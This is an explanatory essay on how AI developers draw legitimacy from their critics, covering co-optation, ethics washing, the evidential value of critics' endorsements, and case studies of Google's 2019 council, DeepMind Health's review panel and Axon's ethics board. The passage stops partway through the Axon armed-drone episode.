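# How AI developers use relationships with their critics as a source of legitimacy

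## What does it mean to gain legitimacy from critics?

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of its artificial intelligence (AI) work. It dissolved the council nine days later, after people inside and outside the company objected to its membership. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) recounts that the members were unpaid volunteers who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore.

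AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, deal with their critics in many ways besides councils. A critic here is a person or group that is publicly known for objecting to a developer's conduct or products, or is independent enough that the public expects them to object. Working with critics can change what a developer does, and it can make the developer look more trustworthy even if nothing changes.

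### Legitimacy and how developers claim it

Legitimacy is the general belief among an audience that an organisation's conduct is proper. The audience may be the public, regulators, staff or investors, and these groups may disagree with one another. Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three forms. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people approve of it because they get something from it, moral legitimacy when they judge that it is doing the right thing, and cognitive legitimacy when it is easy to understand and, eventually, taken for granted. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer describe cognitive legitimacy in terms of subconscious assumptions, by which people place an organisation in a category they already know.

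Developers' own writing contains examples of all three kinds. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) draws on 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made up of the top 25 search results for each company on words such as "safety", "harm" and "trust". OpenAI's assurance to business customers that it does not train its models on their data by default is a bid for pragmatic legitimacy. Its statement that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is a bid for moral legitimacy. Anthropic makes a bid for cognitive legitimacy when it compares the testing of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights for new aircraft, because this places an unfamiliar activity in a category that people already accept.

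Critics mostly supply moral legitimacy, because they are known for judging conduct. They may also supply cognitive legitimacy, though more slowly. If enough developers keep a panel of outside advisers, people may start to see such a panel as something every responsible AI company has, and stop asking what it does.

De and colleagues mainly studied how the three companies present themselves as the right people to manage the risks of AI. OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with the technology's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The sentence is about OpenAI's own strategy, but it also implies that people who only advocate have less to offer than people who build. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, it named both the board members who would lead it, including its chief executive, Sam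 Altman, and the former national security officials the committee would consult. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body that helps it keep to its public mission. Anthropic also gained a public endorsement from its relationship with an outsider when a trustee wrote in the same document that conversations with the company's leaders "made clear that Anthropic takes these challenges seriously".

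Google, by contrast, argued that self-regulation, alone or shared with government, is the most practical answer to the vast majority of AI problems, but conceded that it would be "undemocratic" to let companies set the standards for some contentious uses. De and colleagues interpret this concession as strengthening Google's case for self-regulation in all other uses.

De and colleagues also found companies inviting participation while asking for restraint in regulation. Anthropic, for example, welcomed collaboration "from across the AI ecosystem" and asked that regulation be "as surgical as possible". From passages like these, they conclude that the language of participation often masks engagement that is only symbolic. But a company can consistently want both outside advice and narrow regulation. The study also relied on public documents written by the companies, and De and colleagues acknowledge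 that they saw no internal records and that others might interpret the texts differently. The documents show the grounds on which developers ask to be believed, but not whether readers believed them or whether the people named on the committees ever changed a decision.

### Co-optation

Sociologists use the term co-optation for bringing opponents into an organisation to reduce the threat they pose. The classic account is Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and distributed fertiliser in a poor part of the American South. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, sets out the theory Selznick drew from the case. The region's existing institutions could help or block the agency, so it took them in as partners. It called this a "grass roots" policy and treated existing local leaders as representatives of the people.

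The TVA ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their advisers in each county, who were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby for the better-off farmers. Selznick found that, under the influence of these partners, the agency gave up much of its plan to keep land around the reservoirs in public ownership and sided with them against other federal bodies that were trying to help poorer farmers.

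Selznick's main distinction is between sharing the symbols of authority, which he called formal co-optation, and sharing authority itself, which he called informal co-optation. An organisation uses formal co-optation when it needs to establish that its authority is legitimate, or needs an orderly channel to the public. It gives out seats, titles and some responsibility for carrying out the work, but keeps control of the important decisions. It uses informal co-optation in response to pressure from people who can do it real damage, such as the farm interests in the Tennessee Valley, and changes its policy as a result.

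He also expected formal co-optation to be easier to see than informal co-optation. An organisation has every reason to publicise the formal kind, since much of its purpose is to be seen. It has reason to keep the informal kind quiet, because openly admitting that outsiders steer policy would weaken its claim to be in charge. If that holds for AI developers, the most publicised arrangements are the likeliest to share only the symbols of authority. Some real concessions will leave little public trace, so a thin public record is weak evidence that a critic achieved nothing.

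*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's origins that also examines Selznick's book, puts more weight on open conflict and domination among New Deal factions. The distinction between symbols and authority does not depend on which history is right, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the agency's experience as a law of organisations.

Co-optation also has drawbacks for the organisation that does it, because cooperation creates commitments with consequences that nobody planned. Betz summarises the question for a leader as "cooperation for what and with whom and at what price?" Outsiders face a version of the same question. In another book, on communist parties, Selznick described the dilemma of a small group that wants to work through larger ones. The group has no effect if it stays apart, but it may be absorbed if it joins.

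### Regulatory capture and ethics washing

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The means include lobbying, the prospect of jobs, and cultural capture, which works through shared identity, status and personal ties and needs no payment. Capture targets officials and co-optation targets opponents, but the two can overlap because critics also advise governments. A legislator who discounts a developer's opinion on who should pay when an AI system does harm may listen to the same opinion from an academic whom the developer consults. Lobbying alone does not amount to capture. Google has publicly urged governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, as De and colleagues report, but even if that advice is self-serving, it does not show that any rule moved against the public interest.

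Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible without changing conduct. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that much talk of ethics in technology policy had become a soft substitute for law. His example is a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stressed how ethically the company behaved. The company had received 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this.

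Wagner proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethics scheme seriously. It should involve everyone with a stake early and regularly, and provide for independent outside oversight, which need not be public. It should make clear how and why decisions were taken, and keep to a stable list of standards chosen for defensible reasons. Ethics should not replace fundamental rights, and the scheme should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Because the first two conditions call for outsiders, a convincing imitation of a serious scheme would also need critics, which makes their presence hard to interpret.

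Suspicion of companies' appeals to ethics can go too far. Bietti (2020) warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that the reaction against ethics washing had turned into a habit of dismissing moral philosophy altogether as a mere communications strategy. Bietti argued that moral inquiry is a way to evaluate any proposed policy, including an ethics board, and that a company's misuse of the word "ethics" is no reason to abandon that inquiry.

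Biddle and colleagues suggest identifying ethics washing by behaviour rather than motives, because outsiders can observe behaviour but can seldom observe intentions. On their account, a company is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics but does not act on it. They also ask whether a company's ethics office has power, meaning the ability to get other parts of the company to do what they otherwise would not. Drawing on organisation theory, they say that a powerful office must deal effectively with uncertainties that matter to the company, be hard to replace, and be so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work. Google's 2019 council did not meet at least the last of these conditions.

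The standard suits a department better than an outside critic. Almost no developer's work would stall without a particular outside adviser, yet an adviser with no formal power can still win an argument. Biddle and colleagues allow that an office without power might do some good. They also describe offices that have real power but still serve as cover, because they have too few staff for the size of the company or because managers skip their reviews when a deadline is close. An office's position in the organisation is therefore a useful clue, but the developer's decisions are better evidence. *When There’s no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes a researcher who joins an AI project on the promise that the team will carry out his ethical recommendations, then finds that his colleagues dispute them, set them aside or ignore them.

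### Testing an arrangement for influence

Developers bring critics closer in five main ways:

- Advisory boards: the developer appoints outsiders to give advice, which is usually not binding.
- Invited red-teaming: outsiders deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can find the faults.
- Embedded evaluation: an outside assessor works inside the developer with access close to an employee's, sometimes under a redaction right, which lets the developer remove information from the published report.
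- Partnership with advocacy groups: a developer and a group that has criticised it campaign for the same measure.
- Summits and public dialogues: developers and critics meet before an audience.

The same four questions apply to each case: which decision changed, what would have happened otherwise, who could see the disagreement, and what the developer gained in public.

Influence is the hardest thing to establish, because it means a change in a developer's decision that would not have happened without the critic. A decision here is something observable, such as a postponed release or a rewritten rule, so meetings and reports do not count by themselves. If a developer delays a model after invited red-teamers report a fault, its own staff may have found the same fault a week earlier, or the delay may have had a commercial cause. A plan dated before the critic's objection would help to show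 whether the critic made the difference, and so would the conduct of a rival that faced the same pressure with no critic inside. Often neither is available, and nobody outside the company knows whether the critic changed the decision.

The visibility of a critic's objections matters because if the critic objects in private and the developer goes ahead, the public sees only the critic's name beside the product and may take it for approval. The developer's public gain can be a favourable headline, an endorsement to quote to regulators, or an easier time recruiting staff who had doubts.

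Applying the questions to Google's council gives an odd result, because the critics who had influence were the ones nobody had invited. The council changed nothing, as it never gave any advice. The people who publicly objected to it did change a decision, since Google dropped the regular meetings it had planned. The episode made Google look worse.

A critic can often influence a developer and give it legitimacy at the same time. A developer that fixes a serious fault on a critic's advice and then says so improves both its conduct and its reputation, and some of the improvement in reputation is deserved. Proof that a developer gained from a relationship therefore doesn't show that the critic failed. A developer may also make a real change and still be using the critic, because approval tends to spread to things the critic never examined. A critic who secured one change to how a company tests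 its models may lend credibility to its lobbying, its treatment of staff and its next release. It is therefore useful to compare the size of the change with the amount of trust the developer gained from it.

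## Why does a critic's presence persuade people?

Most people cannot test an AI model for themselves, so they judge it partly by who vouches for it. They learn more from a critic's praise than from that of the developer's friends, which means little because they would probably have praised the model anyway.

### What an endorsement tells an audience

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much more a critic's endorsement should persuade people than a friend's. Suppose that half of all AI products are safe, and that a friend of the developer endorses 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 safe products and 100 unsafe ones, the friend endorses 175, of which 95 are safe, so the friend's endorsement raises the chance that a product is safe from 50% to only 54%. Suppose a critic endorses 40% of safe products and 5% of unsafe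 ones. The critic endorses 45 of the same 200 products, of which 40 are safe, so the critic's endorsement raises the chance to 89%.

This critic's endorsement carries weight because the critic is eight times as likely to endorse a safe product as an unsafe one, compared with about 1.2 times for the friend. This is true even though the critic is often wrong and withholds approval from most of the safe products. A critic who endorsed 5% of products regardless of safety would be just as hard to please, but the endorsement would provide no evidence that a product was safe.

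The political scientist Randall Calvert made the general argument in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), which models how a rational decision maker uses imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied it to foreign policy. A leader can learn something from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation that a neutral adviser could not have told them. The same reasoning applies to objections. If the friend in the example declines to endorse a product, the chance that it is safe falls from 50% to 20%, but if the critic declines, it falls only to 39%. A developer therefore has most to gain from an opponent's approval and most to lose from an ally's objection.

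Newspaper endorsements seem to persuade more readers when they are surprising. Knight and Chiang's *Media Bias and Influence* (2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) studied endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. It compared survey answers from people whose newspaper had already endorsed a candidate, about 12% of the 32,014 surveyed, with those of similar readers who had answered earlier. It also estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, based on the paper's ownership and its readers' politics. By this estimate, the New York Times had a 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore in 2000, and its endorsement won over less than 1% of its readers. Surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3% of theirs.

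Once Knight and Chiang accounted for how surprising a newspaper's endorsement was, the endorsement itself had no detectable effect. The finding weakened when they allowed for separate trends among each newspaper's readers, and even surprising endorsements moved only about 3 readers in 100. The finding supports the idea that people discount a friendly source, but it also suggests that one endorsement changes few minds.

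Those newspapers openly told readers whom to vote for. Much of what AI developers publicise is more ambiguous, such as a critic attending a meeting, joining a panel or appearing in a photograph. The table applies Bayes' rule to that case, and to a developer that asks ten critics and publicises any who agree.

| What the audience learns | Chance of this if the product is safe | Chance of this if it is unsafe | Resulting chance that it is safe |
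|---|---|---|---|
| A friend endorses it | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| A critic endorses it | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| A critic attends the developer's event | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| At least one of ten critics endorses it | 99% | 40% | 71% |
| Exactly one of ten critics endorses it | 4% | 32% | 11% |

Attendance is weak evidence that the product is safe, because in this example the critic is almost as willing to attend when it is unsafe. Anyone who mistakes attendance for endorsement will believe that the product is 89% likely to be safe, when the right figure is 55%. People do make this kind of mistake. *Study: Nonprofits put brand at risk in corporate partnerships* (2009) describes a controlled experiment in which two marketing professors found that the public can easily mistake a company's link with a nonprofit for the nonprofit's endorsement. One of them, Stacy Landreth Grau, called such inferences "wrong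 but desirable for the company".

The last two rows differ only in what the developer reveals. Even if the product is unsafe, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent critics will endorse it. An audience that knows the developer asked ten critics, but not how many agreed, should therefore put the probability that the product is safe at 71%. If the audience also learns that the other nine declined, it should conclude that the product is probably unsafe. Real critics read one another's work and often agree, so asking ten of them gives a developer fewer than ten independent chances of an endorsement. The number asked still matters, and developers rarely publish it.

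### Being heard

A critic's presence may also persuade people that a developer makes its decisions fairly, whatever they think of its products. Psychologists call the chance to state one's views about a decision "voice". In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a goal for it. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest gave none.

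The students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change the goal, but they still rated the procedure fairer than those who had no say. A feeling of control explained some but not all of the effect of having a say, which suggests that people also value being heard for its own sake.

These students were judging a procedure that applied to themselves. In AI, the closest counterpart is the critic, who may leave a meeting with a better opinion of the developer's procedures even if the developer had already decided, and may then say so in public. It is less clear whether onlookers react the same way, since they know only that the developer listened to somebody else, though they may feel represented if the critic shares their worries. The finding also makes it hard to evaluate an advisory board by asking its members whether the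 company listened to them, because people can sincerely answer yes when they have had no influence.

### Restraint that forestalls a law

Critics threaten developers partly because they can campaign for regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves first. In their model, organising and lobbying take time and money, so consumers campaign only if they expect to gain more from a law than they spend on winning it. If an industry has already improved its conduct, a law would add less, and consumers have less reason to campaign.

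As a simplified example, suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 30. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and gains a net 70. If the industry volunteers restraint worth 71, a law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost. This kind of pre-emption leaves both sides better off, because the public gains 71 instead of 70 and the industry avoids the stricter law.

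Adding a critic to the example can change that. The public may not know what the restraint is worth, and a critic's apparent approval may lead people to value it at 71 when it is really worth 40. They then give up the campaign and end up 30 worse off than if they had fought. The critic may also be the person who would have organised the campaign. If the critic works with the industry instead, and this raises the cost of campaigning from 30 to 60, the industry can stop the campaign by offering restraint worth just over 40.

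Outside pressure can nevertheless lead to real improvements. Maxwell and colleagues used growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation, and found that American companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals in response to a greater threat. Egorov and Harstad (2017) later built a model in which the result depends on whether the regulator is active. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and activists benefit from being able to pressure them directly. With an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to forestall regulation, and the same private bargaining helps companies and harms activists.

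Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for regulation among voters, activists and government officials. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again. The descriptions varied in what companies promised (packaging with 70% or 30% recycled content) and how many took part (all or half). Fairly modest promises reduced support for strict rules in all three groups.

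The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra (2019) described simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when the whole industry made a demanding one. If people respond to AI in the same way, one developer's advisory panel will do little to weaken demand for a law, but a similar panel at every leading developer might weaken it a good deal, even if none of the panels has much power.

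By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied practices such as cage-free egg production and found that a company's announcement of a change can increase public support for a law requiring it, though the effect depends on people's politics. The two results may be compatible, because Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws stricter than anything the companies had offered, whereas Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory. A developer that accepts outside testing might therefore increase support for compulsory testing and reduce support for a licensing system, but nobody appears to have tested this on AI.

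### Audits, feedback and partnerships

The most direct evidence on trust in AI companies comes from an experiment by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, which asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary companies. The companies differed in five respects, including how much they explained about their technology and whose standards they followed. A company with the least favourable description in every respect scored about 2.9. Fully explaining how the technology worked added 1.8 points, and following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.6. Considering how the technology would benefit society added 0.7, or 1.5 if the company also used customers' feedback to guide development.

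Listening to outsiders therefore added about 0.8 points, slightly more than adopting an outside standard did. But participants were told that the company used the feedback, whereas the public usually knows only that a real developer asked for comments. The outsiders in the experiment were also customers, who are less adversarial than critics, so the experiment is better evidence for listening in general than for any particular kind of panel.

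Outside audits have wider support. In a survey experiment on 3,002 people, participants gave AI companies credit for carrying out audits, and more credit for an external audit than for an internal one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which makes the case for such audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies or direct testing by government. Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman found in *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility* that customers would rather have governments than firms regulate AI.

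How an audit is conducted can persuade people more than its findings do. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, reports experiments on 2,000 Americans about audits of election results. Who conducted the audit and how mattered much more to voters' confidence than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If the same holds for AI, a developer could let an independent auditor publish some faults without losing much trust. It could also gain trust from an audit that looks independent but examines very little.

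Evidence on ethics boards and similar bodies is thinner. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compares surveys of AI researchers and the American public, offers one hint. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), the public's average score was 1.33 for technology companies and 1.35 for the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies together with academics and campaign groups. Including outsiders gave the partnership no visible advantage, though the questions about the two were not identical and many respondents had probably never heard of the partnership.

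Partnerships with campaign groups and charities can raise opinions of a company while lowering opinions of its partner. GlobeScan's *Increased misgivings about NGO-corporate partnerships in major emerging economies* (2012) reports a poll in 23 countries in which 53% of people said they would respect a charity or campaign group less if it partnered with a company. In China the figure had risen from 46% in 2003 to 78%. Yet most people said they would respect a company more for such a partnership. The answers are old and concern hypothetical partnerships, but they suggest that the company and its partner take very different risks.

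The effect also depends on the company's reputation. The University of Florida's *Reputation matters in partnerships between businesses and nonprofits* describes an experiment in which a partnership improved attitudes towards companies with weak reputations, while nonprofits gained most from partners with strong ones. A distrusted developer therefore has good reason to seek a respected critic, but the critic has less to gain than it would from working with a trusted developer.

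A critic who loses credibility also becomes less useful to the developer. Suppose people come to believe that the critic in the earlier example endorses 20% of unsafe products instead of 5%, and still endorses 40% of safe ones. The critic's endorsement then raises their estimate of the chance that a product is safe to 67%, instead of 89%. A developer that wants a critic's approval to keep its value should therefore want the critic to continue objecting, though it may be tempted to give up that future value for a launch with less criticism.

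### Regulators, staff and investors

Regulators may inspect a company less because of its outside relationships. Innes and Sam (2008) studied a voluntary American programme for reducing toxic pollution, and describe lighter scrutiny by environmental authorities as a possible motive for joining. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that a favourable audit could help a company show a court or regulator that it followed best practice and that someone else, such as a user, is to blame for some harm. A developer can benefit in this way even if the public never hears of the audit.

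A critic's presence probably persuades a developer's staff less than it persuades the public. Employees can often see whether the critic's advice changed anything, and they know which requests managers turned down. AI researchers in the 2021 survey gave technology companies an average trust score of 0.98, compared with the public's 1.33. But many of those researchers did not work for a leading developer, and the survey had no question about whether outside critics would raise their trust.

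Investors already rely on financial auditors as outside examiners. Accounting Today's *Institutional investors trust audits, but want independence* reports a survey of 300 institutional investors by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the American audit profession. The survey found that 91% trusted the accuracy of audited financial statements, but 35% were very or extremely concerned about whether audit firms were independent of their clients. Unlike most AI critics, financial auditors have legal duties and professional standards. Investors may also value a critic for reasons other than its approval, such as early warning of a fault that could lead to a lawsuit.

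### Public distrust in late 2026

Americans remain wary of AI after years of developers appointing advisers, inviting testers and meeting their opponents. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

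These polls do not establish whether any one advisory board or audit raised trust, because their questions are about AI in general. Someone who thinks the technology is moving too fast may still trust one developer more than another. The polls also cannot show how people would have answered if developers had not worked with their critics. Distrust may lead companies to seek out critics, so the companies with the most outside advisers could be among the least trusted even if the advisers raised trust.

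A real effect could also be too small for polls to detect. If one adult in ten hears about a developer's new panel, and the news changes the minds of 3% of them, as the most surprising newspaper endorsements did with their readers, national opinion moves by 0.3 percentage points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error about ten times as large. Detecting the effect would take an experiment that tells one group about a real arrangement, doesn't tell another, and compares how much each group trusts the developer.

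## What have advisory boards changed?

Advisory boards commit a company to very little, since it can ignore their advice. Four of them have enough of a public record to compare. The table also includes OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is more than advisory because it can hold back a new model.

| Body | Mandate | Who chose the members | What members could publish | What happened in a dispute |
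|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside AI council (2019) | Advice on AI ethics | Google | Never put to the test | Google dissolved it before it gave any advice |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel (2016–2018) | Scrutiny of work with British hospitals | DeepMind | Whatever they wished, including a compulsory annual report | DeepMind replied in public, then moved the work to Google and the panel ended |
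| Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Advice on AI products for police | Axon at first, later with the board's approval | Views on a product once it was public | Axon took its advice on facial recognition and overrode it on armed drones |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (from 2025) | Advice on users' well-being | OpenAI | No right announced | OpenAI said it would go ahead, then shelved the feature |
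| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (from 2024) | Authority over model releases | Drawn from OpenAI's directors | No right announced | It can hold back a release |

### Google's outside council

The protests that ended Google's council were about who sat on it. According to the Press Herald, one of the eight members Google had named, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, turned down the seat within days because he did not think the council was the right forum for him. More than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her past remarks, which they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google scrapped the whole council instead of replacing her.

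Google's employees had won a similar dispute before, when they pushed the company to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video. Google depends on their work, which gave them leverage that an unpaid adviser lacks.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, disagreed that the council was only for show. She pointed out that companies like Google worry about legal liability and want to be able to demonstrate that they tried to build their products properly. These concerns give a company a reason to listen to its advisers, and also to keep a record of consulting them, which is useful in court whether or not the advice was good.

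### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind set up a health division in 2016. The company was already working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free had supplied the patient data in the deal that Wagner criticised.

DeepMind asked nine outsiders to scrutinise its health division on unusually free terms. They signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts they chose at DeepMind's expense. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. The members were unpaid, and Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* put the panel's budget at £50,000, which it overspent by £9,315 in its first reporting year. Suleyman and King (2017), two DeepMind executives, wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind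 Health* that they had wanted people who "could be angry and critical".

The panel's first report, in July 2017, was milder than the findings of Britain's data protection regulator, which had just found the original deal unlawful. The reviewers criticised the agreement's lack of clarity but saw no evidence that DeepMind had breached its contracts, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The regulator's finding was against the hospital, however, and the panel also held the health service ultimately responsible for any legal breach, so the two conclusions differ less than they appear to. Privacy specialists quoted in Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* generally approved of the panel's findings but noted that no member specialised in data protection, the subject of the controversy. The panel had hired a lawyer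 to advise it on that subject.

DeepMind's reputation benefited from the report even though parts of it were critical. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, commended the company for giving the reviewers "unfettered access" without non-disclosure agreements, and urged other companies to copy the arrangement. He was praising the panel's design, which was public, and it was too early to know what the panel would change.

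DeepMind Health had promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", yet its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud storage. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) said it thought the storage was secure but asked DeepMind Health to explain in simple language what the promise meant. The panel also asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to break a promise. It recommended that DeepMind find a way to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

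That was in June 2018. On 13 November, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, and Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reported that the panel was closing because it was a governance structure for a British entity and the work would now be global. The reviewers had asked whether the company's voluntary safeguards could outlast a decision by its owners, and the move to Google ended their own panel.

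The following April, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that panel members had questioned how much information they received and how much weight their recommendations carried. This seems at odds with Shah's praise for their access, which the reviewers' second report had described as "broad".

It is difficult to find a decision that the panel changed. DeepMind agreed to let the reviewers judge it each year against 12 principles they had written, but the panel ended before the next annual assessment. In August 2017, a month after the panel's first report, the company began a consultation with patients, carers and health workers. *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) acknowledged that the reviewers had raised the subject. The timing suggests that the panel influenced the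 consultation, but DeepMind had been working with patients since September 2016 and might have expanded that work anyway.

### Axon and facial recognition

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. In 2018 it created an ethics board that could advise on its AI products but not approve or reject them. Much of what the public knows about how the board works comes from its unusually frank *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019).

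Axon invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join its new board. Most declined, some partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. In April 2018, 42 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the board instead. They asked it to declare real-time facial recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances. They also warned that an ethics process would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities.

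By 2019 the board had 11 members, including lawyers, technologists and former police leaders. Axon picked the first members, and the board suggested and ratified later ones. Each member could take $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help pay for the board's staffing and report. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings, and the company promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

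The confidentiality rules made the board's influence hard to measure. Members could speak freely about a product once it was public, but had to keep secret any idea Axon dropped during development. The board believed its deliberations had changed which products Axon developed and how it designed them. If so, outsiders cannot check some of its most complete successes, the ideas it persuaded Axon to drop.

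The best-documented success concerns facial recognition. In June 2019 the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

Axon might have kept face matching off its body cameras even without the board. Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported that Smith had told investors in 2018 that the technology wasn't accurate enough, and by the time of the board's report nobody at Axon was working on adding face matching to a product. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, also kept the feature off its cameras for proactive identification, citing its own ethical principles. But the board first met in April 2018,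 the same month as the open letter, so either may have contributed to Smith's doubts. Smith said in 2019 that without the board Axon might have moved ahead before it understood what could go wrong. Most likely, the board turned his doubts into a public promise, which is harder to abandon quietly.

The board also secured some smaller changes. Axon trained its employees on implicit bias at the board's suggestion. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members also credited themselves with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media and with Axon's support for legislation on licence plate readers. These are the members' own claims, but they had little reason to flatter Axon in a statement attacking it.

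The promise on facial recognition lasted about six years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras in December 2025. *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald, describes a trial with about 50 officers and two watch lists. One list had 6,341 people whom police had flagged as, for example, violent or an escape risk, and the other had 724 people with serious criminal warrants. Officers did not learn of any match while on patrol, because staff analysed the results later at the station.

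Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing. He wanted the company to publish the evaluations behind its claim that the technology had improved. In 2019 the board had asked that the technology be far more accurate, perform equally well across races and other groups, and be adopted only through an open democratic process. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people.

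The public process was also limited. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the city's police commission had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection because it was only a test. A fault stopped the matching system for a week. The police commission's chair expects the police to report on the trial before taking it further.

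Axon described the test as research, not a product launch, so it has not fully reversed its position. But in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that if anyone should explore the technology, it should be Axon, in part because of its "reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate". The board had helped Axon earn that reputation, and Axon was now using it to support a trial that the board's former chair opposed.

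### Axon and the armed drone

More than a year before the dispute became public, Axon first told the board about its idea for a drone carrying a Taser, which police would use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot. Because members knew Axon could overrule them, they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they had begun writing a public report.

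On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to develop armed drones for schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. The board had never considered that use. Friedman told The Markup, for *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he had begged Smith not to go public without first consulting the board, which Axon's own rules required.

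In its announcement, as Police Magazine reproduced it, Axon acknowledged that a majority of the board had advised against police use of the drones. A reader could still have thought that the board had reviewed the project and that Axon had weighed its advice, but the members had reviewed a different, narrower plan.

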